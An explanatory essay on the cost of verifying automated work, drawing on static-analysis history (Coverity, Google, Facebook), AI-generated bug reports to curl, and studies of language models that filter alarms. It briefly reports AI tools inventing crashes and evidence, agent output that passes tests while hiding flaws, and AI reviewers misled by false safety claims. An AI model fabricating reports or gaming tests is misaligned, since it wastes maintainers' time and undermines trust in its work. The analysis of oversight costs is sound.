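Feedback delay is the time it takes to learn how a piece of work turned out. It is milliseconds for code that fails to compile and years for a venture capital investment. A delay raises the cost of verification even when the check itself is quick, because whoever approves the work remains responsible until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee many problems. At a given wage and level of experience, work with a feedback delay of a year costs 365 times as much to verify as work with a delay of a day.

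A task is worth automating if automating it costs less than the wage. It is worth verifying if verifying it costs less than the verification budget, which is the most that anyone will pay for the check. These two conditions divide work into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

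Mathematical proofs and predictions of how proteins fold can be in the safe zone, because people can check the answer without knowing how the AI found it. Corporate strategy moves into the risk zone once agents can produce it cheaply, because people must wait years to see its results.

The verifiable share is the part of agents' work that falls in the safe zone. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. If agents can cheaply do 80% of tasks and people can afford to verify 50%, the gap is 30 points. More computing power raises the first share towards 100% but doesn't directly raise the second.

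Automation may even reduce the second number. In the model, people gain experience by doing routine work or practising in simulations, and they gradually lose it. If automation halves the time they spend on both, their experience eventually halves, and at a given wage every check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop. They cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where AI mostly replaces people's work. The decline is evidence of fewer trainees, but any shortage of experienced checkers would take years to develop. The paper also describes a Codifier's Curse, in which senior experts who correct an agent produce data that can train it to work without them.

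Some of the unchecked work that firms deploy will meet a measurable target but fail the purpose behind it, such as code that passes every test but contains a hidden security hole. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting waste and risk a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work looks like genuine output and other people bear much of the damage. If this waste and risk grow faster than useful output, the result is a "Hollow Economy" in which activity is high but largely useless.

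### Where the argument is weak

In the model, unverified work never adds to productive capacity. Alignment is the degree to which agents' work serves what people want. With 1,000 agents, a verifiable share of 60% and an alignment of 90%, the 600 verified agents add to productive capacity. Of the 400 unverified ones, a tenth, or 40, drain resources. The other 360 do what people want but add nothing because nobody checked them. This is hard to accept, because in the earlier two-hour example, an unchecked agent that was right 95% of the time saved most of the work, even after counting the damage from its errors.

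This assumption changes how soon the economy turns hollow. Suppose a bad agent wastes five times as much as a good one adds, and people can verify only 30% of the work. Under the paper's formula, each extra agent then makes the economy poorer unless alignment is above 91%. If aligned but unverified work counts at full value, the threshold drops to 76%, so agents would have to be much less aligned to make the economy poorer.

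The best reply is that good average results can hide the risk of rare disasters. Suppose an agent is right 99.9% of the time, gains one unit with each success and loses 2,000 units with each failure. On average it loses about one unit per task, yet it has a 61% chance of completing 500 tasks without a failure, and users who saw that record would think it was excellent. Catalini and colleagues compare such agents to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that looked very successful until hidden risks destroyed it. Jones adds that weak links make this worse, because when an economy depends on every link, damage to one can greatly harm the whole economy.

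Errors can also be correlated. If thousands of firms use the same agent, it may fail at all of them during the same unusual event, so bad results at some firms won't be offset by good results at others. Using AI to check AI has a similar weakness. If an agent errs 5% of the time and an independent checker misses 10% of those errors, one output in 200 contains an error that gets through. If the checker shares the agent's blind spots and misses 80% of the errors, the rate rises to one in 25. The paper assumes that this correlation is strong but doesn't estimate it.

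Buyers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work may also refuse to pay extra for checking, which drives careful suppliers out of the market. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules and insurance partly for this reason. These replies are good reasons to check some kinds of work much more carefully, but they don't justify assigning zero value to all other work. Zillow, one of the paper's own warnings, is a mixed example. Its pricing algorithm overvalued houses in 2021, but the company took the loss itself and closed the business.

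The equations also don't produce the strict cap claimed in the paper. Verified agent work equals the verifiable share multiplied by the number of agents, so at a fixed share, ten times as many agents do ten times as much verified work. The model then combines this work with human steering and verification using an elasticity of 1, which puts no ceiling on output. Output would be capped only if the verifiable share kept falling as the number of agents grew. Catalini and colleagues argue that it will, because experts' hours cannot grow with the volume of work. That is plausible, but the verification cost in the model depends only on the kind of task, not the amount of work. They leave a full formal treatment of these extensions to a later version.

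In the model, the share can fall as people lose experience, but this effect is too large because the model assumes that they learn nothing from checking. People may learn less from reviewing code than from writing it, but they surely learn something.

Another difficulty is that, in an extension of the paper's model, pay rises faster than experience, so experts check faster but each check costs more. If twice the experience brings 2.8 times the pay, a check takes half as long and costs 41% more. By the same formula, a loss of experience would make checking cheaper, but the argument about junior workers depends on it becoming more expensive. The argument could still hold if a shortage of experts pushed up the pay of those who remained, but the core model takes wages as given. It also leaves out the possibility that higher pay would attract more people into checking.

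Human verification stays scarce in the model partly by definition, because the paper reclassifies a check as execution as soon as it becomes measurable. Suppose a company replaces an hour of reading billing code with an automated test of a hundred invoices. Most people would say verification had become cheaper, but the paper counts the test as execution and only what remains as human verification. Some human verification will therefore always look hard to automate, however little of it is left. The model does, however, let monitoring tools shorten the feedback delay, which makes more work affordable to verify.

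Catalini doesn't treat what remains as permanent either. In an interview with Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, he calls software special because it has the fastest feedback and the most automated tests, and he expects other fields to become measurable too. He predicts that machines will be able to replace human intuition about the unknown in less than a decade. He also thinks better tools and clear prices for risk can turn verification into a finite economic problem. This view is more moderate than the paper's claim of a strict cap, and it fits the model better.

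The paper offers no calibration, so it doesn't show how far the cap has receded by then. The answer depends heavily on the share of work people can verify, which the paper doesn't estimate for any industry. With an alignment of 80%, and a bad agent again wasting five times what a good one adds, the paper's formula implies that each extra agent makes the economy richer if people can verify 60% of the work and poorer if they can verify 30%.

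## Why programmers abandoned noisy bug-finding tools

Many programmers stopped looking at the alarms from static analyzers much sooner than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would justify. Economic models generally assume instead that people check a machine's work whenever the check is worth its cost.

A static analyzer searches source code for places that break a programming rule. One such rule is that code which takes a lock must later release it. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, and if one part never releases it, the others may wait forever. Chou, Chelf and colleagues, in *A couple billion lines of code later*, a set of slides about the commercial analyzer Coverity, give this example from the Linux operating system:

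```c
lock_kernel();
if (!de->count) {
    printk("free!\n");
    return;
}
unlock_kernel();
```

The analyzer follows each possible path through the code without running it. If the condition on the second line holds, the code returns without unlocking. The alarm is correct, and the fix is to unlock before returning.

Here is an invented example of a false alarm:

```c
if (urgent) lock();
write_record();
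if (urgent) unlock();
```

Each "if" can go two ways, so a simple analyzer considers four paths. It raises an alarm about the one where the code locks and never unlocks. But that path can't happen, because it requires "urgent" to be true on the first line and false on the third, and nothing in between changes it.

A more precise analyzer would detect that the two conditions are the same, but no analyzer can get every case right. Suppose some code takes a lock, runs a second program and then returns without unlocking. The code reaches that return only if the second program stops, and no analyzer can determine that for every program. So any analyzer that always gives an answer will miss some bugs or raise some false alarms.

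Xie, Naik and colleagues (2005) describe a trade-off between missed bugs, computing time and the user's time in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*. An analyzer that guarantees to catch every bug of a certain kind may overwhelm its users with false alarms. They expected people to accept this many false alarms mainly where a single missed bug could be catastrophic. Coverity's developers gave up the guarantee and tried to find as many serious bugs as they could with few false alarms.

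### What it costs to find a real bug

The human time needed to find one real bug is

time per real bug = time to check an alarm / precision

If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, the results are as follows.

| Precision | Alarms checked per real bug | Human time per real bug |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 5 hours |
| 30% | 3.3 | 50 minutes |
| 50% | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 70% | 1.4 | 21 minutes |
| 90% | 1.1 | 17 minutes |

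Raising precision from 5% to 50% saves four and a half hours per bug, while raising it from 50% to 90% saves only 13 minutes. If catching a bug prevents 500 minutes' worth of damage, as in the earlier two-hour task, checking alarms is worthwhile at any precision above 3%. On these numbers, programmers should tolerate many false alarms.

Coverity's customers didn't abandon its bug-finding tool. The company turned a research tool into a product in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) reports that false positive rates above 30% easily caused problems, because people began to ignore the tool and missed real bugs among the false ones. The company aimed for less than 20% on its established checks. Yet finding a real bug takes 21 minutes at a 30% false positive rate and 15 minutes with a perfect tool, so the extra time is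 very unlikely to be why programmers abandoned noisy tools.

Part of the problem was that users tended to decide a tool was bad if roughly its first three alarms were false. If errors were independent, this would happen to about 3% of users when 30% of alarms were false, and to about 22% when 60% were. The real figures were probably higher, since an analyzer that gets one piece of code wrong is likely to get similar code nearby wrong too.

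Users also rejected correct alarms. One programmer insisted that the C language lets a program write one element past the end of an array, which it doesn't, and Coverity's staff could not persuade the programmer otherwise. More often, users labelled any message that confused them as false. Bessey and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which distrust leads users to label complicated real bugs as false positives, which lowers their trust further. For example, if 70 of 100 alarms are real but users wrongly dismiss 20 of them, the tool appears to have a false positive rate of 50% instead of 30%. The time spent per recognised bug also rises from 21 minutes to 30.

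This made better analysis less useful than the developers had expected. An alarm that depends on a long chain of reasoning is harder to follow, so users are more likely to reject it even if it is correct. For many years Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, because the errors were too hard to explain to users, though not too hard to find. The company also usually chose to raise fewer false alarms when the alternative was to find more bugs, so its users' impatience made it miss more bugs.

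Still, some users accepted false positive rates of 70% or more, particularly people who worked in security, according to Chou and colleagues. At 70%, each real bug takes 50 minutes to find, which is worthwhile if it prevents a break-in. In a trial at a chemotherapy machine maker, Coverity's analyzer found a mistake in code for mixing drugs, and someone ran out of the meeting to fix it.

### How false alarms pile up

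Even a fairly precise analyzer can end up with a list of mostly false alarms. Chou (2005), in *False positives over time*, explains that developers fix the real defects and leave the false positives in the code, where the analyzer finds them again. Suppose the first run raises 100 alarms, and the developers fix the 80 that are real. A month later, new code adds eight real alarms and two false ones. The list now contains 30 alarms, eight of them real, so its precision has fallen from 80% to 27% although the analyzer is as good as before.

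Coverity recorded which alarms users had dismissed so that it wouldn't show them again, but it had to recognise each one even after the surrounding code had changed. Users very much disliked seeing dismissed alarms come back. They could also mark false positives in the source code, but Chou found that they wouldn't do this until the tool had proved good at finding bugs.

### FindBugs at Google

Google's experience suggests that many true alarms also weren't worth developers' time. Between 2006 and 2011, the company tried three ways of getting its developers to use FindBugs, a free Java analyzer, and *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) explains why each failed.

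In 2006 Google began running FindBugs every night over its whole codebase and listing the results on a dashboard. The analyzer found hundreds of bugs, but few developers looked at the dashboard because checking it wasn't part of their usual work and separating new alarms from old ones was distracting.

A small team then sorted the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers joined a company-wide "Fixit" week to work through the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, or 44% of those reviewed. Developers fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. If each review took 15 minutes, the engineers spent nearly 1,000 hours reviewing warnings, or 34 minutes per bug reported and 93 minutes per bug fixed, not including the time spent on fixes.

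The precision of FindBugs was 44% if a reported bug counts as a success, or 16% if only a fixed one does. Many of the bugs were real but too unimportant to fix. The code was already in use, so testing and code review had probably caught most of the serious mistakes. According to Google's slides on its use of static analysis, some reports were also out of date or went to the wrong person, and developers thought some bugs were too unlikely to matter.

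Google next had FindBugs post its alarms automatically as comments on code under review. Developers could hide false positives and filter the comments by the analyzer's confidence rating, so they didn't all see the same results. Google dropped this system in 2011 when it replaced its code review tool, partly because effective false positives had made developers lose confidence in FindBugs. Its later analysis platform was much more successful and set a far stricter limit on such alarms from its analyzers.

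William Pugh, one of the creators of FindBugs, argued in the abstract of a 2009 talk that finding real defects isn't enough to justify a tool. The important question, he wrote, is whether developers could improve the software more by spending their time on something else. If an hour spent writing tests prevents two bugs of similar importance, an analyzer that takes 50 minutes per bug is a poor use of time even if every bug is worth catching. This makes the programmers' impatience look more reasonable. The earlier calculation was also generous in assuming a 500-minute bug, given how many real bugs Google's engineers left unfixed.

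In 2013, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 20 developers to find out why static analyzers weren't more widely used. All 20 thought the tools were beneficial, but the obstacles they named included false positives and the way the tools presented warnings. The sample is too small to show how common each obstacle was, but the findings are consistent with Coverity's experience that an alarm has to be understandable as well as correct.

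### AI-written reports at curl

A developer who is tired of an analyzer can turn it off. Bug reports from strangers are harder to stop, as the maintainers of curl discovered. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. In 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an attacker could exploit. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities.

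Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, reported in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that only about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, well below the share in earlier years. He classed about 20% as "AI slop". In one typical example, the function supposedly at fault didn't exist, and the AI had made up the crash and the technical evidence. Many other bad reports had no clear signs of AI, though Stenberg often suspected it.

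Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team spent between 30 minutes and three hours each on every report. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours per genuine vulnerability if 5% of reports are genuine. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all of that time.

Stenberg tried to discourage bad reports. As LWN describes, the project added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026.

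The quality of the reports then improved sharply. In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem and that 15–16% of reports were now confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Ending the payments may have deterred people who were guessing in the hope of a reward, but Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools. His explanation is supported by the fact that maintainers of many other projects saw the same change, which the end of curl's bounty can't explain. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* names maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js among those who agreed.

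The maintainers still had more work than before. By May 2026, curl was getting more than one report a day (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). The table compares that with the first half of 2025, assuming four hours of work per report in both periods.

| | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 2 | 7 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 5% | 15% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | one every ten weeks | about one a week |
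| Hours of checking per confirmed vulnerability | 80 | 27 |
| Hours of checking per week | 8 | 28 |

By the measure that mattered for static analyzers, the reports had become three times as good. But the team's weekly workload had also more than tripled. Stenberg wrote in his weekly mail of 24 October 2026 that about ten reports arrived each day during one stretch that month. At four hours each, they would have kept five people busy full time.

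The four-hour estimate may now be too low. In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg said each issue takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. A maintainer can quickly see that a function doesn't exist, but has to investigate a plausible flaw. Reports now often include a helpful demonstration of the problem, but they are also repetitive and run to hundreds of lines. Because many people use the same AI tools, the team also receives duplicates, which are worth little even when they are accurate.

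In November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from OSS-Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic's AI searches open-source projects for security flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

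The last finding had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

Of the scanner's reports, 91% were real bugs, a rate that would have pleased Coverity's customers, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the second figure somewhat. Users had never run into most of the bugs. As with FindBugs, the alarms were mostly correct but unimportant. Stenberg still considered the reports high in quality, but wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

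### Precision, volume or cheap reports?

Low precision was the main problem in 2025. The curl team received only two reports a week, but it had to assess every one, and only about one in twenty described a genuine vulnerability. Some of the others identified ordinary bugs, as Stenberg mentions in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Dealing with the bad reports also took an emotional toll. In 2026 precision improved, but the maintainers became more overloaded because of the volume of reports.

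The number of reports grew because they had become easy to produce. Finding and demonstrating a flaw used to take researchers a lot of work, which limited the number of reports and gave researchers a reason to check them before sending. Now, Stenberg says, producing a demonstration takes a prompt or two. Scientific journals have the same problem with AI-written papers, because one person sends the work and another has to check it.

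Ease of generation alone isn't enough to cause this trouble. FindBugs alarms also took Google almost no effort to generate, but Google could stop generating them. curl can likewise turn off the AI analyzers it runs itself. It can't safely ignore outside reports, because some describe real vulnerabilities that could harm its users. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg adds that some maintainers sell curl support and have a contractual duty to provide secure releases. The project can't simply dismiss minor vulnerabilities either, because a reporter can appeal to the international programme that catalogues vulnerabilities, and someone else will list a genuine flaw if curl won't.

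A firm that runs its own agents is in a better position because it can give them less work when its reviewers fall behind. But a developer there who submits an agent's pull request may leave most of the checking to a colleague, much as people who report bugs to curl leave it to the maintainers.

curl has responded by sharing the work and rationing what it accepts. Since 26 October 2026 it has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, so that more people can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. The project has also seen a steep rise in pull requests written with AI, and Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their agents have made. Each contributor may now have only two pull requests open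 at a time, whether or not they use AI.

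## How low-false-alarm analysis pipelines were built

After FindBugs failed at Google, the company designed its next analysis platform, Tricorder, around what developers would tolerate. Tricorder began showing alarms in the code review tool in July 2013. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues judge analyzers by their effective false positives in *Tricorder*, a 2015 paper about the platform. These include correct alarms that nobody acts on, but not mistaken alarms that lead someone to make the code more readable.

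Before Google adds an analyzer, someone runs it on existing code and checks a sample of its alarms by hand. Developers should feel that at least 90% of them point to a real issue. Once the analyzer is in use, Google tracks three buttons that appear beside each alarm. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with it, the author can click "Apply fix" to accept a suggested correction, and either can click "Not useful". Google then calculates

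not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / all clicks on the three buttons

At 10%, the analyzer went on probation and its author had to show progress. Above 25%, Google could turn it off immediately. By 2018, the Tricorder team was disabling any analyzer above 10% until its author improved it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* says its first author chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seemed to suit developers and other companies used similar limits.

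In early 2018, developers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, "Apply fix" about 3,000 times and "Not useful" about 250 times, a not-useful rate of 3%.

The not-useful rate has a serious weakness because it doesn't count alarms that developers ignore. Suppose developers see 100 alarms, click "Please fix" on 18, click "Not useful" on two and ignore the other 80. The not-useful rate is 10%, but by Google's definition 82% of the alarms were effective false positives. The rate also leaves out some useful alarms, which makes it too high, because many developers fix a problem before a reviewer has clicked anything. Google couldn't measure how many alarms developers had looked at. Sadowski and colleagues treat the clicks as a sign of annoyance, which is reasonable to track because Coverity's users gave up on noisy tools long before the wasted time would have justified it.

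Other figures based on user feedback need the same caution. Sonar, which sells the SonarQube analyzer, reports that 3.2% of the 137 million issues on which it received user feedback in 2025 were false positives. On a benchmark of small Java programs, many written to look vulnerable when they aren't, a free version of SonarQube flagged 95% of the safe programs. Users' own code is much less tricky, but neither figure gives the false positive rate a new customer should expect.

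### Better wording and ready-made fixes

Clicking "Not useful" also lets a developer file a bug report with the analyzer's owner, and many of these reports were caused by confusing wording. For one analyzer, 75% of them came from people who had misread the message. Another analyzer checked calls to a text-formatting function that accepts only one kind of placeholder, %s. About once a week someone mistakenly complained that one of its alarms was wrong. The complaints stopped after the team changed the message to state that the function accepts only %s.

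Feedback could take weeks to produce a fix. In 2014 a faulty update to an analyzer for code documentation sharply raised its not-useful rate. The analyzer's author found the cause in the click records and bug reports, but the fix came out nine weeks later.

Google also encourages authors to attach a suggested fix to each alarm. The fix saves the developer some work and explains the problem better than a message can. Many developers seem to open the fix just to see what is wrong, then make the change in their own editor.

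For some checks, Google allowed no effective false positives. These checks run in the compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. Google's developers had ignored compiler warnings, so the company made each alarm an error that stops the code from compiling. Before switching on a new check, the team ran it over the whole codebase and sent every affected project a correction to approve. Of the developers Google surveyed about these corrections, 57% were happy to get one, 41% were neutral and 2% thought it had just made work for them.

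All this limited what Google could look for. Its compiler checks have to concern correctness, be easy to understand and, if possible, come with an automatic fix. Even the alarms in code review came from fairly simple analyzers that mostly looked for suspicious patterns in one place. Tracing how data moves between distant parts of a program would have required a large investment, and most research tools that do it raised too many false alarms. Facebook, which did build such tools, found in 2017 that for several kinds of bug, more than half of its fixes involved more than one procedure (a named block of code that other code can call). Analyzers that look at one procedure at a time would have missed those bugs.

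### The same alarms at a better time

Facebook's analyzer, Infer, first ran overnight on the company's whole Android codebase. The team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 alarms to the developers who seemed best placed to deal with them. Almost nobody fixed anything, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the alarms were false. Facebook then had Infer comment on each change while it was under review, and developers fixed more than 70% of the problems it reported. If 20% of the alarms were false, developers fixed nearly 90% of the real ones.

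Facebook's developers gave two explanations. Someone who receives an alarm about old code has to put aside their current work and remember, or learn, how that code works, while a developer whose change is under review is already thinking about the code. The right person to fix an old problem is also hard to find, since whoever caused it may have left the company, but a new change has an obvious owner.

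The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, and timing probably doesn't explain all of the difference. The overnight list covered old code, whose worst bugs had probably already been fixed, as with FindBugs at Google. Similarly, in Google's surveys, developers considered 74% of the issues that stopped their code from compiling to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already accepted. Still, Infer's false positive rate was the same in both trials, so precision can't explain why one failed and the other succeeded.

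An analyzer has to be fast to comment during code review. Facebook aimed for 15 to 20 minutes per change and had Infer report only problems that the change introduced. Google hides most alarms on lines that the change doesn't touch. Hiding old alarms also prevents the build-up of false positives that Chou described at Coverity. But old bugs then stay in the code until someone looks for them separately.

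### Ranking alarms or hiding them

An analyzer can often estimate how likely each alarm is to be real, and ranking alarms by that estimate lets people review the likeliest ones first. Suppose it raises 200 alarms, of which 90% are real in the top half and 30% in the bottom half. Showing only the top half gives a precision of 90% and finds 90 bugs. Showing everything finds 120 bugs but lowers precision to 60%. Recall, the share of real bugs that reach a person, is 75% in the first case, counting only bugs the analyzer flagged, since nobody knows how many it missed. At 15 minutes an alarm, each of the 30 extra bugs takes 50 minutes of review to find, which is reasonable for a serious security flaw but too long for a badly named variable.

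Google decided against ranking alarms. Letting individual developers filter them had already worked badly with FindBugs, and some people gave up on fixing problems that their colleagues kept adding. Filtering also hid faults in the analyzers. One C++ checker had been running on Objective-C files by mistake, and the Objective-C developers had hidden all its results. After Google removed the severity ratings, tried to show only important alarms, and made disputed analyzers optional for whole projects, people began to report the faults.

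Facebook kept its less certain security alarms but sent them to security staff instead of developers. Its analyzer, Zoncolan, comments directly on a developer's change only when that kind of alarm has a very good record. Less certain alarms go to a security engineer on duty, and the rest go on a list that security staff work through. Over six months, Zoncolan caught 211 severe problems in changes under review and 122 through the full list. The total would have been more than a third lower if Facebook had relied on review comments alone.

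This approach needs specialists who will put up with more false alarms than ordinary developers will. Facebook also accepted a lower fix rate for some hard problems. Developers acted on only about half of Infer's alarms about data races, which occur when parts of a program access the same data at once and at least one changes it. They still valued the alarms because such bugs are very hard to track down by other means. The makers of the data-race detector gave up their original aim of proving that code had no data races so that they could deliver the tool in time for a big rewrite of the Android app.

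### AI models that sort alarms

Since about 2023, researchers and firms have tried using language models to dismiss false alarms before people see them. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 433 alarms from the advertising division of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Reviewers had already found that 105 were real and 328 were false.

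Accuracy is a poor way to judge such a filter. One older machine-learning system in the study was 76% accurate but useless, because it dismissed every alarm, including the real ones. Asking a language model whether each alarm was real raised precision only from 24%, the figure for the unfiltered alarms, to between 26% and 29%. The best method had the model work through the conditions under which the program could reach the suspected bug. It achieved 93% precision and 75% recall with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 83% precision and 88% recall with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

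At Tencent, a developer spends about ten minutes on each alarm, and a second person spends another ten on each one the developer calls false. The table applies those times to the 433 alarms. The last two columns add the damage from missed bugs, counted as 100 or 500 minutes per bug, and assume that people make no mistakes.

| | Real bugs missed | Hours of checking | Total hours, 100-minute bugs | Total hours, 500-minute bugs |
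|---|---|---|---|---|
| People check every alarm | 0 | 127 | 127 | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4 filters first | 13 | 22 | 43 | 130 |
| GPT-4o filters first | 26 | 15 | 59 | 232 |

The filter with the highest precision saves about six and a half more hours of checking than the Claude filter but misses 13 more bugs, so it makes sense only if catching a bug is worth less than half an hour of checking. The Claude filter saves 105 hours, or about eight hours for each bug it misses. If catching a bug is worth more than that, people should keep checking every alarm. The models cost between two and twelve cents an alarm, which hardly affects the comparison.

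Two things make the filter look better in practice. People who read 328 false alarms will probably dismiss some real ones, and if they dismiss 13, the filter misses no more bugs than they do. A larger share of Tencent's alarms are also false than in the sample. Du and colleagues left out many records with missing code, and with those included, more than 90% of alarms were false. If 90% were false, the Claude filter would save about 23 hours of checking for each bug it missed, but its precision would fall from 83% to about 62% because it would let through more false alarms. Precision measured at one company may therefore not hold at another, even if the filter works equally well at both.

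Neither filter met Tencent's requirement of 90% recall. Du and colleagues suggest using the model in place of one round of human review. If a developer checked every alarm, the model did the second check, and the developer looked again where the two disagreed, the work would take roughly 75 hours. A bug would be lost only if both missed it. Du and colleagues also report that a model's written explanation cuts the time for a human check from about ten minutes to three. At that speed, people could do both rounds themselves in 38 hours. Some of the time saved may come from people trusting the explanation instead of reading the code.

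In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) used agents to filter out false alarms. The agents could search the code and open other files. On the same Java benchmark where SonarQube did badly, four analyzers together flagged 98% of the safe programs. The best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, reduced that to 6% but also dismissed 22% of the real vulnerabilities.

The rate of those mistakes varied widely by type of flaw. The agent missed about 1% of the flaws that let an attacker slip commands into a database query, but 77% of the weak encryption flaws and 85% of the weak hashing flaws (hashing turns data into a short code and is often used to protect passwords). It could follow where data went, but often treated outdated cryptography as bad style rather than a vulnerability. A firm with these results could let the agent dismiss database alarms and send all cryptography alarms to people.

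Xiong and Zhang also tried agents on 50 alarms from real Java projects. The table shows three models running in the same agent software, OpenHands.

| Model | False alarms removed | Real vulnerabilities wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 39% | 0% |

Fewer than 20 of the alarms were real, so the figures in the last column are very rough. Still, choosing an agent only by the share of false alarms it removed would have meant picking the one that dismissed most of the real vulnerabilities. In a further test on 50 alarms from C and C++ projects, the best agent removed 95% of the false alarms and wrongly dismissed one real one. Xiong and Zhang advise against letting agents suppress alarms automatically. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

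AI models also seem to make a different kind of mistake from Coverity's users, who distrusted correct alarms. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one fixed, with notes that supposedly came from an analyzer. Some notes falsely claimed a necessary safety check was present, and others falsely claimed it was missing. With false assurances, the share of vulnerabilities the models detected fell by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

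Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. In one test, models verified each note separately and were then shown which notes had failed. This recovered 12 percentage points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for another was half as large and could have been chance. So a firm that feeds an analyzer's results to an AI reviewer should worry more about false statements that code is safe than about false alarms.

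### Bug finders that bring evidence

A bug finder can also test a suspected bug before anyone else has to. If it suspects that a certain web page will crash a browser, it can write the page and open it to check. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried AI code audits with older models such as GPT-4 but got too many false positives to use them widely. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), this changed when agents became able to write and run test cases that reproduce a bug, and to drop suspected bugs they couldn't reproduce.

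Having an AI reproduce bugs before people review them can save a lot of time. Suppose the AI flags 1,000 suspected bugs, of which 50 are real. If people spend 15 minutes on each, they need 250 hours, or five hours per real bug. If the AI can reproduce 40 of the 50 and drops everything else, people need ten hours, or 15 minutes per bug, but they miss the ten real bugs that were hard to trigger.

Reports with good evidence still vary in importance. In early 2026 Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports over two weeks. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) says that Mozilla issued 22 public vulnerability notices as a result, 14 for high-severity flaws. That is about one notice for every five reports. By comparison, curl's maintainers accepted 11% of the findings from Anthropic's scanner as vulnerabilities in November.

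Mozilla then built its own system on top of its existing testing tools. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 security bugs that the system found using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla doesn't say how many findings its engineers rejected, so the system's precision can't be calculated from these figures.

They also aren't directly comparable with curl's. Mozilla rates certain kinds of memory error as high in severity without determining whether an attacker could use them. A testing tool detects these errors automatically, so the rule saves a lot of expert time and makes Mozilla less likely to dismiss a dangerous bug, but some of the bugs it fixes urgently may be harmless. curl's maintainers investigate each claim more closely and have a stricter definition of a vulnerability.

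Even with good evidence, people still had a lot of work to do. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, and others sorted the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla says the work involved long days over several months. Once bugs had become easy to find and confirm, the limit was how fast people could fix them and review the fixes.

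### What carries over to agents

A firm can track how often reviewers reject its coding agents' work on each kind of task, as Google does for its analyzers, and stop delegating the kinds that are rejected too often. But a 10% limit would usually be much too strict, because a person has to do any task the firm stops giving to an agent, whereas nobody has to do the job of an analyzer that Google switches off. In the earlier example of a two-hour task with a 30-minute check, delegation saved time whenever the agent was right more than 25% of the time.

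For the same reason, an agent can't become more useful just by attempting less. Google and Facebook made their tools more precise partly by not reporting doubtful cases. Suppose a firm has ten of these two-hour tasks. An agent that attempts all ten and gets 80% right reduces the work from 20 hours to nine, including checks and repairs. A cautious agent that attempts only five and gets them all right has perfect precision, but it leaves people ten hours of work on the other five, even if nobody checks its output. The cautious agent would be the better choice if errors were likely to go undetected and do serious damage.

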